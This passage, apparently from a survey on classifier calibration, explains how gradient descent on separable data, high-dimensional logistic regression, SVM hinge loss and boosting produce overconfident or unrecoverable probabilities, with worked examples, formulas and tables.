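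Suppose an input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its label matches its sign with probability 0.8. A model with logit wx is calibrated when w = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which gives the matching label a probability of 0.8. We draw one training point at +1 and one at −1. There is a 64 per cent chance that both labels match their inputs' signs, and we assume they do.

Both training points have the signed logit w, so the average training loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)). Its slope is −1/(1 + e^w). Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small, with time t equal to the number of steps times their size. Here it follows

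dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w).

Multiplying by 1 + e^w and integrating from w = 0 at t = 0 gives

w + e^w = t + 1.

For large t, w is close to ln t, as the theorem predicts. On new data, the expected log loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.2w, because a fifth of the labels do not match and the loss on each of those is higher by w. The calibration error (CE) is the gap between the predicted probability and 0.8.

| Time t | Weight w | Predicted probability of matching label | Training log loss | Test log loss | CE |
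|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.496 | 0.585 | 0.19 |
| 4.4 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 0.107 | 0.543 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.924 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.381 | 0.199 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 2.763 | 0.20 |

The classifier is right on 80 per cent of new inputs in every row, which is the best any classifier can do. With only one feature, the direction of w cannot be wrong, so the deterioration is due entirely to the growth of the weight. After t ≈ 29, the test log loss exceeds 0.693, the loss of the untrained model, which predicts 0.5 for every input.

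The training data don't show when the descent reaches the right probability. If the true probability were 0.95, the same two points would produce the same path, but the probability would be right at t ≈ 21 instead of 4.4. Choosing when to stop therefore requires information from outside the training set, such as the loss on held-out labels.

### Rising log loss on held-out data

Soudry and colleagues prove that the test log loss in the second-to-last column is typical. If the maximum-margin classifier gets at least one point in a validation set wrong, the log loss on that set grows at least in proportion to ln t. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs (passes through the training data) 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, even though the validation error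 fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. If nearly all of the validation loss came from mistakes, the average loss per mistake rose from about 4 to about 13. A loss of 13 corresponds to giving the true class a probability of about 2 in a million.

They concluded that the loss was rising because the weights were getting larger, not because the model was getting worse, and recommended watching the validation error instead. This is sound advice for someone who needs only labels, but for someone who needs probabilities, larger weights can make the model worse without raising the validation error. In the two-point example, that error would stay at 20 per cent as the weights grew.

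### A lower bound on the probability error

In one dimension, the example's result is likely only in a tiny sample. With 20 training points at ±1, the chance that all labels match is only about 1 per cent, and a mixture of matching and non-matching labels keeps the weight finite. In high dimensions, such a mixture no longer keeps the weights finite, because a separating classifier can use irrelevant features to fit the labels that don't match.

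Wu and colleagues analyse this case for data that follow a logistic model exactly. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the label is +1 with probability σ(w\*·x) for some true weights w\*. The signal strength is ‖w\*‖_Σ = √(w\*ᵀΣw\*), the standard deviation of the true logit. It is finite, so every input's label is noisy. If Σ has rank at least n, the number of training examples, the training data are almost surely separable.

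Their Theorem 4.1 concerns any sequence of weights whose length goes to infinity and whose direction converges to a unit vector v, provided that v·x actually varies between inputs. Gradient descent on separable data produces such a sequence. The theorem states that the expected log loss on new data goes to infinity and that, in the limit,

probability error ≥ exp(−C‖w\*‖_Σ),

where C is a constant greater than 1.

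The proof uses inputs x whose norm is not unusually large, whose true logit is at most 10‖w\*‖_Σ in absolute value, and which lie at least some small distance a from the limiting boundary, so |v·x| ≥ a. A random input meets all three conditions with positive probability.

1. Because the true logits in this set are bounded, both labels have a probability of at least 1/(1 + exp(10‖w\*‖_Σ)) at every input in it.
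2. Once the direction of the weights is close enough to v, every logit in the set has a size of at least a/2 times the length of the weights. As the weights grow, the predictions in the set therefore go to 0 or 1.
3. The gap between the prediction and η(x) thus stays above a positive number throughout the set, and so does its average square. The less likely label also keeps turning up at a fixed rate, and its log loss grows in proportion to the length of the weights.

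The bound does not depend on the number of samples, so more data does not help as long as the dimension stays larger than the sample size and training continues to convergence. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the same data gets close to the true probabilities if it stops early enough.

The formula can be wrong when the signal is very weak. If w\* = 0, then η(x) = 1/2 everywhere and the probability error tends to 1/4, but the formula gives 1 or more. The last lines of the proof give a bound that avoids this problem, exp(−20‖w\*‖_Σ) times the probability of the chosen set. However, this bound is extremely small for ordinary signals, falling below 10^(−17) at ‖w\*‖_Σ = 2.

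We can calculate the actual limit from an identity in the first section, which says that the expected squared loss equals the probability error plus the average of η(1 − η). When every prediction is 0 or 1, the squared loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so its average is the test error rate. In the limit, therefore,

probability error = test error rate − average of η(1 − η).

At ‖w\*‖_Σ = 2, the average of η(1 − η) is about 0.15 and the lowest possible error rate is about 22 per cent. Even if the weights have exactly the right direction, the probability error tends to about 0.07, or a typical gap of 0.27 between the predicted and true probability, and errors in the direction add to this. Always predicting 0.5 gives a squared loss of 0.25, so an interpolating classifier with a test error rate above 25 per cent ends up with a larger probability error than this constant prediction.

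### The limit of calibration error

A classifier can be far from η(x) and still be calibrated, so Theorem 4.1 does not determine ordinary CE. Suppose first that all predictions are exactly 0 or 1. The gap between prediction and label frequency is the fraction with label 0 among inputs with prediction 1, and the fraction with label 1 among inputs with prediction 0. Each gap is the error rate for that group of inputs. CE averages the gaps over all inputs, so it equals the test error rate.

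Real predictions never quite reach 0 or 1, and exact CE can jump when predictions change slightly, so the limit needs an argument of its own. Let ŷ be the predicted label, 1 if f > 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Among inputs with the same prediction f, the gap between ŷ and the label frequency is the fraction of mistakes, and its average over all inputs is the test error rate. CE uses f in place of ŷ, and these differ by 1 minus the confidence. It follows that

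|CE − test error rate| ≤ average of (1 − confidence).

This inequality holds at any point in training. In the two-point example at t = 10, the test error rate is 0.20 and the average of 1 − confidence is 0.10, so CE is at least 0.10, which is its actual value. As the weights grow, the average of 1 − confidence goes to zero, and CE tends to the test error rate of the limiting direction. The inequality also holds for top-class ECE, with any bins and any number of classes.

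Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, state this limit for overparameterized networks trained with log loss. They saw a small image model approach it when trained on 10,000 synthetic pictures of cars and trucks. Early in training, the model's test ECE was below 0.05, although its test error was above 20 per cent. By the end, the test ECE had risen almost to the test error, while the training ECE was close to zero.

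Knowing how noisy the labels are does not necessarily prevent this. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) studies a loss that corrects for labels corrupted at known rates. With infinite data, minimizing this loss would recover the true probabilities of the clean labels. The paper also considers a model that perfectly fits an idealized training set containing every input once, each with one noisy label. With or without the correction, the model's confidence is 1 everywhere, and its calibration error is 1 minus its accuracy on clean labels. With a single label per input, the loss always favours an extreme prediction. For example, if corruption flips a fifth of the labels in a two-class problem, and the model assigns probability p to the observed label being the clean one, the corrected loss is −ln(0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)), which is still smallest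 at p = 1.

Label noise also puts a lower bound on the limit of CE. Every classifier's test error rate is at least the average of min(η, 1 − η), so the limit of CE is too, whatever the direction of the weights.

The maximum-margin classifier can come close to the minimum. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, study two clouds of points centred at μ and −μ in d dimensions, with a small fraction r of the labels corrupted. If d is large enough compared with the number of samples, and μ is long enough but not too long compared with d, the test error rate of the maximum-margin classifier is, with high probability, at most

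r + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d),

where c is a positive constant. The second term vanishes if ‖μ‖⁴ grows faster than d. With 5 per cent of labels flipped at random, the classifier would fit all the flipped labels in the training set and still be right on nearly 95 per cent of new ones. If training continued indefinitely, its confidence would approach 100 per cent and its CE would approach 0.05.

### When extreme probabilities do little harm

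*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes a logistic model with very large weights as nearly a step function, and as clearly overconfident unless the labels are almost deterministic. This exception matters in practice because if a classifier is wrong on one new input in a thousand, its calibration error tends to 0.001 as the weights grow, so a confidence close to 1 is nearly right.

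*Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (Shamir, 2020) gives conditions under which the test error stays this small. It proves that a linear classifier's error rate on new data settles at roughly 1/(γ²n), up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the margin and n the number of samples, and stays there however long training continues. By the inequality above, CE then tends to a number no larger than this error rate. The result is consistent with Theorem 4.1 because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it assumes that the whole population is separable, so there is no label noise, whereas in their model only the training sample is separable.

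Stopping too early can cause a larger calibration error than training too long. If the matching label in the two-point example has a true probability of 0.999 instead of 0.8, the predicted probability at t = 10 is 0.90, which is underconfident by 0.10. The prediction reaches 0.999 at t ≈ 1,005, and if training continues forever, CE rises only to 0.001. The test log loss still grows without limit, but very slowly. At t = 1,000,000 it is 0.014, compared with 0.008 for the true probabilities.

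## Overconfidence in high dimensions before the data become separable

If no linear classifier can separate the training data, log loss has a finite minimizer, and gradient descent converges to it. But with many features per sample, the fitted probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, even if the labels follow a logistic model. The error grows as the data approach separability. Separable data are the extreme case of this effect, where the weights grow without limit.

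### When a finite estimate exists

In the proportional regime, the logistic maximum-likelihood estimate goes from almost certainly existing to almost certainly not existing as d/n rises past the separability threshold h(γ). Candès and Sur prove that this change happens in a window whose width shrinks like n^(−1/2).

Their proof reduces separability to whether a random subspace meets a cone. With Gaussian inputs, we can rotate the features so that the first carries the whole signal and the other d − 1 are pure noise. We then multiply every feature by the label, ±1, and call the resulting vector of n values for the first feature V. The data are separable if some combination of the noise features, added to some multiple of V, has no negative entry. The combinations of noise features form a random subspace of dimension d − 1 in n-dimensional space, and the vectors that would complete a separation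 form a convex cone. A random subspace almost always misses a cone if its dimension is below the expected squared distance from a standard Gaussian vector to the cone, and almost always meets it if its dimension is above. Dividing this threshold by n gives the formula for h(γ) from the first section.

When the true logit has standard deviation √5, a finite estimate requires roughly three samples per feature (h ≈ 0.33), compared with two when the labels are pure noise.

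This theorem keeps the signal strength fixed while n grows, so it doesn't cover signals that are very strong relative to the sample size. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, prove a version for any sample size. Let B be the larger of e and the length of the true weights w\*. With standard Gaussian inputs, the estimate exists with high probability if n is at least a constant times B·d, and a sample size of this order is also necessary. When n is large enough, the expected log loss on new data exceeds that of the true probabilities by an amount of order d/n.

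A stronger signal makes it easier to estimate the direction of the weights, which determines the predicted labels, but harder to estimate their length. Chardon and colleagues cite bounds by Kuchelmeister and van de Geer for a closely related model. Up to logarithmic factors, the error in direction is at most of order √(d/(Bn)) and the error in length is at most of order B^(3/2)·√(d/n), where B is the signal strength. If the signal becomes four times as strong, the first bound halves and the second becomes eight times as large.

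The B·d rule does not hold for all light-tailed inputs. When the features are independent coin tosses with values ±1, whether the rule holds depends on the direction of w\*. For some directions, the estimate behaves as it does with Gaussian inputs up to signal strengths of order √d, but for others it does so only for signals of constant strength.

### Inflated coefficients below the threshold

Logistic regression can be overconfident even with five samples per feature, although textbook advice often treats five or ten as enough for classical theory to apply. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) fitted a model to 4,000 samples with 800 features. The true logit had a standard deviation of √5, so about 95 per cent of the true probabilities lay between 0.011 and 0.989. The estimates centred on 1.499 times the true coefficients,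 whereas classical theory predicts that they centre on the true coefficients. The estimates for irrelevant features had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with a classical prediction of 2.66. Many inputs whose true probability was far from zero received a predicted probability close to zero.

Their theory describes each estimated coefficient as α times the true one plus Gaussian noise. Three equations, which depend only on d/n and the signal strength, determine α and the size of the noise. With ten samples per feature and the same signal, α is 1.168. It tends to 1 as d/n goes to zero and grows without limit as d/n approaches the separability threshold. The theory's predictions were also accurate for simulated genetic data, in which each feature took only three values.

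The coefficients are inflated because the model fits noise. Combinations of irrelevant features can explain part of the label noise in the training set, which makes the labels look more predictable than they are. Maximum likelihood then fits a steeper sigmoid, which enlarges the coefficients of the relevant features as well. In least-squares regression, fitting noise makes the coefficients more variable but does not inflate them on average.

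Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, describe how the model fits noise at each training point. In the proportional regime, the logit of a training example behaves like the logit of a new example plus λ(Y − p̂), where Y is the 0/1 label, p̂ is the fitted probability and λ is positive. Fitting therefore moves each training logit towards the example's label.

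We can't tell from the training data that the weights are too large. The calibration slope is the factor by which we would have to multiply the logits to minimize the log loss, allowing for a shift in the intercept. On the training set it is exactly 1, because the weights already minimize the training loss and rescaling them can't lower it. On new data it is below 1 if the logits are too large.

Statisticians often try to correct for such optimism with the bootstrap, which refits the model to samples drawn with replacement from the training set. Park and Lee prove that the standard correction can remain biased in the proportional regime even with unlimited resamples. A bootstrap sample contains about 63 per cent of the distinct training examples, so each refit has more features per distinct example than the original fit. When d/n is small and the signal is close to zero, the corrected calibration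 slope is about 1/2, although the true slope is close to 0.

Their alternative needs no refitting. It subtracts λ(Y − p̂) from each training logit, with λ chosen so that the average of λv/(1 + λv) over the training set equals d/n, where v = p̂(1 − p̂). With Gaussian inputs, the adjusted logits give consistent estimates of the log loss and Brier score on new data.

### The norm-and-angle formula

To find out how much the errors in the weights distort the probabilities, Bai and colleagues define the calibration error at level p as

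Δ_p = p − (frequency of label 1 among inputs with predicted probability p).

For p above one half, a positive Δ_p means the classifier is overconfident at level p. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and η(x) = σ(w\*·x), so ‖w\*‖ is the standard deviation of the true logit. Let ŵ be the fitted weights and θ the angle between ŵ and w\*. We can then derive the label frequency in four steps.

1. An input has the prediction p if ŵ·x = σ⁻¹(p), where σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Its coordinate in the direction of ŵ is therefore σ⁻¹(p)/‖ŵ‖.
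2. The vector w\* has a component of length ‖w\*‖·cos θ along ŵ and a component of length ‖w\*‖·sin θ perpendicular to it.
3. The component along ŵ contributes (‖w\*‖/‖ŵ‖)·cos θ·σ⁻¹(p) to the true logit, the same amount for every input with prediction p. The perpendicular component contributes sin θ·‖w\*‖·Z, where Z is a standard normal variable, because perpendicular coordinates of a standard Gaussian vector are independent.
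4. Averaging σ(true logit) over Z gives the label frequency.

The result is

Δ_p = p − E_Z[σ((‖w\*‖/‖ŵ‖)·cos θ·σ⁻¹(p) + sin θ·‖w\*‖·Z)].

This formula holds for any fitted weight vector, including that of an interpolating classifier. It also separates two causes of miscalibration: a weight vector that is too long and one that points in the wrong direction.

If ‖w\*‖ = 2, ‖ŵ‖ = 4, cos θ = 0.8 and p = 0.9, the fitted logit is ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The formula multiplies this by (2/4) × 0.8 = 0.4, which gives 0.88, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The average of σ(0.88 + 1.2Z) is about 0.67, so the classifier predicts 90 per cent when the true frequency is about 67 per cent. The table shows the effect of each cause alone.

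| Fitted weights | Multiplier of the fitted logit | Standard deviation of the noise | Label frequency at p = 0.9 | Δ_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Twice too long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Wrong direction (cos θ = 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Both errors | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Averaged over all inputs, the calibration error (CE) in the last row is about 0.16.

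The error in the fitted direction lowers the label frequency in two ways. It shrinks the multiplier by a factor of cos θ, because part of the fitted logit reflects irrelevant features. It also leaves the true logit uncertain, and averaging over this uncertainty pulls the frequency towards one half. With a multiplier of 0.4, the frequency would be 0.71 without this uncertainty and is 0.67 with it.

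Weights that point in the wrong direction therefore need to be shorter than the true weights. In this example, a length of about 1.28 would make the classifier nearly calibrated, whereas the true length of 2 leaves it overconfident. The best length depends on the angle between the estimated and true weights. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) estimates this angle from data and uses it to correct the probabilities.

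The errors in this example are realistic. With the values of α and the noise from Sur and Candès, the formula gives the following results for their signal strength of √5.

| Samples per feature | α | ‖ŵ‖ | cos θ | Label frequency at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.24 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.168 | 2.82 | 0.927 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.499 | 3.97 | 0.845 | 0.69 |

With five samples per feature, the data are far from separable. Yet events with a predicted probability of 90 per cent happen only 69 per cent of the time, even though the model is correctly specified.

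### Overconfidence at every level

The formula suggests why the error always has the same sign. The component of ŵ in the direction of w\* has length α‖w\*‖, so ‖ŵ‖·cos θ = α‖w\*‖, and the multiplier of the fitted logit is cos²θ/α. The multiplier is below 1 whenever α is above 1, as it is in the solutions of Sur and Candès. The noise moves the frequency further towards one half. Both effects make the classifier overconfident, whatever the value of p.

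Bai and colleagues prove that if n and d grow with d/n fixed at a small enough value, Δ_p tends to a positive limit of approximately C_p·d/n for every p between 0.5 and 1. C_p depends on p and the signal strength, and the overall CE is also of order d/n. Logistic regression can therefore be overconfident when the model is correct and the samples far outnumber the features, so overparameterization can't be the only cause of overconfidence.

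The constant C_p comes from expanding the formula for small d/n. The multiplier is approximately 1 − k·d/n and the variance of the noise approximately s²·d/n, where k and s² depend on the signal strength. With z = σ⁻¹(p), a Taylor expansion gives

C_p = k·z·σ′(z) − ½·s²·σ″(z).

The first term comes from the reduced multiplier, and Bai and colleagues prove that k is always positive. The second comes from averaging over the noise, and its sign depends on the curvature of σ. For positive z, the sigmoid bends downwards, so σ″(z) is negative and the second term adds to the overconfidence. For ‖w\*‖ = 1 and p = 0.9, the terms are about 1.16 and 0.17, so a prediction of 0.9 is too high by about 1.34·d/n. With 100 samples per feature, the gap is 0.013. The approximation becomes less accurate as d/n grows. For the signal of Sur and Candès with ten samples per feature, it gives a gap of 0.079, while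 the full formula gives 0.095.

This bias doesn't appear in classical theory, which fixes d and lets n grow. That theory describes Δ_p as a random error of order 1/√n that is about equally likely to be positive or negative. An upward bias of order d/n is negligible by comparison when d is fixed, but it exceeds the random error when d is much larger than √n.

The order of the CE, d/n, is also smaller than an earlier bound by Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), which applies to any classifier and is of order √(d/n) for logistic regression. The gap between the predicted and true probability of a single input is of order √(d/n), because sin θ is. But Z is positive as often as negative, so most of the gap cancels when we average over inputs with the same prediction. When d/n is small, squared CE is therefore of order (d/n)² while the probability error is of order d/n, so nearly all the probability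 error is information lost by grouping inputs.

To test the theorem, Bai and colleagues simulated logistic data with d = 100, ‖w\*‖ = 1 and d/n equal to 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. They fitted five data sets for each ratio and calculated Δ_p directly from the formula, without a test set. The fits were overconfident at all four ratios, and more so as d/n rose. The average curves almost matched the theoretical limits, even though those limits are for infinitely many features and the simulations used only 100.

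They also tested images, which are not Gaussian, by fitting multi-class logistic regression to the first five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 training images of 3,072 features each. Real labels need not follow a logistic model, so they used the fitted probabilities to draw a new random label for each image, then fitted a second model to these pseudo-labels, which follow a logistic model by construction. Both models were overconfident on test images, especially at high confidence, and the one trained on pseudo-labels was more so. A model can therefore be overconfident on real images even when its assumptions about the labels are correct.

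### A link function that gives underconfidence

The curvature term in C_p suggests that underconfidence is possible. A link function turns the true logit into a probability. Bai and colleagues extend their theorem from the sigmoid to other smooth, symmetric links, each fitted with its matching convex loss so that the model is still correct. If the link bends downwards or is straight at σ⁻¹(p), the classifier is overconfident at level p when d/n is small. A link that bends downwards for all positive logits therefore gives overconfidence at every level above one half.

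If the link bends upwards, averaging over the noise raises the label frequency, which counteracts the effect of the reduced multiplier. To make the upward bend strong enough, they constructed a link very close to

σ(z) = 1/2 + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π,

with the value 0 below this range and 1 above it. Its slope is nearly zero at z = 0 and increases until z = π. For ‖w\*‖ = 1, their condition for underconfidence holds up to p ≈ 0.511. In simulations, the classifier was underconfident for p between 0.5 and 0.51, and only slightly. No link can produce underconfidence at every level, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so every link must eventually flatten out and bend downwards.

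### Probit labels and the approach to separability

As in the first section's counterexample, a model whose link doesn't match the data can stay miscalibrated even with unlimited samples. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, fit logistic regression to labels from a probit model. The label is 1 if w\*·x plus Gaussian noise is positive, where w\*·x has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of τ. With ‖ŵ‖ now standing for the standard deviation of the fitted logit, their formula for the proportional regime becomes

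Δ_p = p − Φ((cos θ/‖ŵ‖)·σ⁻¹(p) / √(sin²θ + τ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It has the same structure as the formula for logistic labels but needs no average over Z. The uncertainty from the wrong direction and the label noise are both Gaussian, so they combine into a single Gaussian variable with variance sin²θ + τ².

For τ = 2, Clarté and colleagues calculate Δ_p at p = 0.75 for unregularized logistic regression. As n/d grows, Δ_p levels off at about 0.0011 instead of falling to zero, because no sigmoid exactly matches the probit curve. The error is small because the two curves have nearly the same shape.

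The overconfidence of logistic regression has little effect on its predicted labels. Clarté and colleagues compared it with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which averages its predictions over all possible weights in proportion to their probability given the data, and which they prove is calibrated at every level. With ten samples per feature and τ = 0.5, the Bayes-optimal classifier had a test error of 17.3 per cent, and logistic regression had 17.4 per cent. Logistic regression was still overconfident because its predictions use a single estimate of the weights without accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate.

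As n/d falls, the data become separable. Clarté and colleagues place the transition near n/d = 2.4 for τ = 2, while the formula of Candès and Sur, applied to probit labels, gives about 2.2. Below the transition, the weights grow without limit and Δ_p tends to p − 0.5, which is 0.25 at p = 0.75. In that limit, only half of the inputs with a predicted probability of 0.75 have label 1.

This limit is consistent with the previous section, where nearly all predictions go to 0 or 1 and CE tends to the test error rate. An input has a prediction of 0.75 only if its distance from the boundary is σ⁻¹(0.75)/‖ŵ‖, which goes to zero as the weights grow. On the boundary, the fitted direction gives no information about the label, so both labels are equally common. The same holds for any other fixed p, so the limit is p − 0.5.

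Inputs with predictions well away from 0 and 1 become very rare as the weights grow. Suppose the labels follow a logistic model with ‖w\*‖ = 2 and cos θ = 0.8, as in the worked example, but ‖ŵ‖ has grown to 100. Only 1.8 per cent of inputs then have predictions between 0.1 and 0.9. Among those with a prediction of 0.9, about 51 per cent have label 1, so Δ_p is already close to its limit of 0.4. An input at distance 1 from the boundary, on the side where the classifier favours label 1, has a logit of 100 and a prediction within 10^(−43) of 1, but only 78 per cent of such inputs have label 1. CE averages over all inputs, so the few near the boundary hardly affect it. As the weights keep growing, CE tends to the test error rate of 0.29.

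## Support vector machines and boosting: scores without probabilities

If the model is correct, more data would fix the errors described so far, because with enough samples the training set stops being separable and the fitted weights approach the true ones. Support vector machines (SVMs) have no such guarantee. They minimize hinge loss, whose minimizer depends only on whether η(x) is above or below one half, so the probability can remain unknown even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Boosted decision trees minimize a loss that does determine η, but they can also give poor probabilities after many rounds of training.

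### What each loss reveals about η

An SVM gives each input a score F(x) and predicts the label from its sign. With labels y = ±1, let m = yF(x) be the signed score. Hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), which falls linearly to zero at m = 1 and stays there. The SVM minimizes the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. On separable data, as the penalty goes to zero, the weights of a linear SVM without an intercept stay finite and converge to the maximum-margin direction. Gradient descent on log loss approaches the same direction.

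Consider all inputs with the same η. For scores between −1 and 1, their expected hinge loss is

η(1 − F) + (1 − η)(1 + F) = 1 − (2η − 1)F.

If η is above one half, this line slopes downwards until F = 1. Beyond that point, the loss on inputs labelled +1 stays at zero while the loss on inputs labelled −1 keeps growing, so the expected loss rises. The best score is therefore 1. By symmetry, it is −1 when η is below one half, so the minimizer is sign(2η − 1). If we convert F to a probability p = (1 + F)/2 and code the label Y as 0 or 1, hinge loss for F between −1 and 1 is 2|Y − p|, twice the absolute loss that the first section used as an example of an improper loss.

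For a smooth loss φ(m), the best score balances the pull of the two labels:

η·φ′(F) = (1 − η)·φ′(−F).

Solving this equation gives the other rows of the table.

| Loss | φ(m) | Best score | At η = 0.6 | At η = 0.99 | Recovering η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | sign(2η − 1) | 1 | 1 | impossible |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 2η − 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | (1 + F)/2 |
| Log | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.41 | 4.60 | σ(F) |
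| Exponential | e^(−m) | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.20 | 2.30 | σ(2F) |

A simple example shows the difference between hinge loss and log loss. Suppose a model with score wx is trained on 1,000 points at x = +1 or −1. If 600 labels match the sign of their input, the average hinge loss is 1 − 0.2w for w between −1 and 1, and the best weight is 1. If 990 labels match, the loss is 1 − 0.98w over the same range, and the best weight is still 1. Under log loss, the best weight is 0.41 in the first case and 4.60 in the second.

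Flexible SVMs behave the same way in the limit. *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) cites a theorem by Ingo Steinwart for SVMs that can approximate any continuous function. If the penalty goes to zero slowly enough as the sample grows, the score converges to the minimizer of the expected loss. For hinge loss, that minimizer is +1 or −1 for almost every input whose η is not exactly one half. Adjusting the outputs afterwards cannot recover η, because the scores for inputs with η = 0.6 and η = 0.99 converge to the same value.

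Real SVMs are usually far from this limit. A limited sample, a penalty or a linear model makes the score change gradually across the input space, and a larger score then often goes with a higher η. This useful relation comes from those restrictions rather than from hinge loss itself.

Squared loss, by contrast, can recover η. In *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove that certain very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss and an L2 penalty, approach η as the sample grows with the dimension fixed. They argue for squared loss over log loss partly because the log-odds become infinite as η approaches 0 or 1, whereas 2η − 1 stays between −1 and 1. The fitted score F can still fall outside that range, and then (1 + F)/2 is not a probability.

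### The price of a sparse solution

Hinge loss has an advantage that explains much of its appeal. An SVM usually computes its score as a weighted sum,

F(x) = Σ αᵢ·k(x, xᵢ),

where the kernel k measures the similarity between the new input and a training example. Only examples with a nonzero coefficient αᵢ matter, and these are the support vectors. The fewer there are, the faster the predictions.

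Bartlett and Tewari show that a classifier cannot have both this sparseness and the ability to estimate η. An example's coefficient is proportional to the slope of the loss at its signed score, so it can be zero only where the loss is flat or has a kink next to a flat part. But recovering η from the score requires the balance equation above, with a nonzero slope for both labels. An input whose η can be recovered this way is therefore a support vector whichever label it has.

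With hinge loss, the share of support vectors among inputs with a given η tends to 2·min(η, 1 − η). If η = 0.9, for example, the 10 per cent of examples with the less likely label are on the wrong side, and each contributes a gradient of magnitude 1 that lowers the score. An equal number of examples with the other label must balance them, and these have margins just below the kink at m = 1. The remaining 80 per cent have margins just above it and contribute no gradient. Averaged over all inputs, the share of support vectors is twice the lowest possible error rate. With squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)², the minimizer is 2η − 1 and every input with a noisy label becomes a support vector.

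Between these two extremes are losses that identify η only in an interval around one half. Bartlett and Tewari study losses of the form h(max(0, t₀ − m)), where h is convex and smooth and has a positive slope at zero. The loss thus has a kink at t₀, after which it is flat. Such a loss identifies η between 1 − γ and γ, where

γ = h′(2t₀) / (h′(0) + h′(2t₀)).

Every example inside this interval becomes a support vector. Outside it, the share of examples that become support vectors falls linearly to zero as η approaches 0 or 1. Their example mixes one third squared hinge loss with two thirds hinge loss. Its slopes are h′(0) = 2/3 and h′(2) = 2, so γ = 3/4, and the best score is 4η − 2, clipped to [−1, 1]. The third row of the next table applies the formula to a mixture that covers the range 0.05 to 0.95.

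| Loss | Range where η is recoverable | Support vectors at η = 0.6 | At η = 0.9 | At η = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | none | 80% | 20% | 2% |
| 1/3 squared hinge, 2/3 hinge | 0.25 to 0.75 | 100% | 40% | 4% |
| 9/11 squared hinge, 2/11 hinge | 0.05 to 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Squared hinge | 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A user who doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 0.96 from one of 0.99 can therefore save some computation. Giving up estimates in the middle of the range saves no computation, because a loss that identifies η at 0.1 makes every example with η between 0.1 and 0.9 a support vector. Log loss and exponential loss are never flat, so they give no sparseness.

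### Boosting as descent on exponential loss

Boosting combines many weak classifiers, often small decision trees, into a strong one. The simplest weak classifier is a stump, a tree that splits the data once, on a single feature. AdaBoost, the best-known version of boosting, starts with equal weights on all training examples and repeats the following steps.

1. Fit a weak classifier g, with outputs +1 and −1, to the weighted data.
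2. Compute its weighted error rate ε and the coefficient α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
3. Add αg to the score F.
4. Multiply the weight of each example by e^(−α) if g is right and e^α if g is wrong, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

The procedure looks arbitrary, but Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, derived it as stepwise minimization of the exponential loss e^(−yF). After any number of rounds, the weight of an example is proportional to its current exponential loss. Adding αg therefore multiplies the total loss by

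(1 − ε)e^(−α) + εe^α,

and the α in step 2 is exactly the value that makes this factor smallest. The factor is then 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is below 1 whenever the weak classifier does better than chance on the weighted data.

Exponential loss identifies η, as the first table shows. Its population minimizer F is half the log-odds, so Friedman and colleagues recover the probability as σ(2F). On this view, boosting is a form of logistic regression with weak classifiers as features, and the loss itself does not prevent good probabilities.

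Separation again causes the problem. If every weak classifier has a weighted error of 30 per cent, each round multiplies the average loss by 0.917, which brings it below 1/1,000 after 80 rounds. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the combined classifier then makes no mistakes on a training set of 1,000 examples, however noisy the labels. After that, scaling up all the coefficients always lowers the loss, as it does for logistic regression on separable data.

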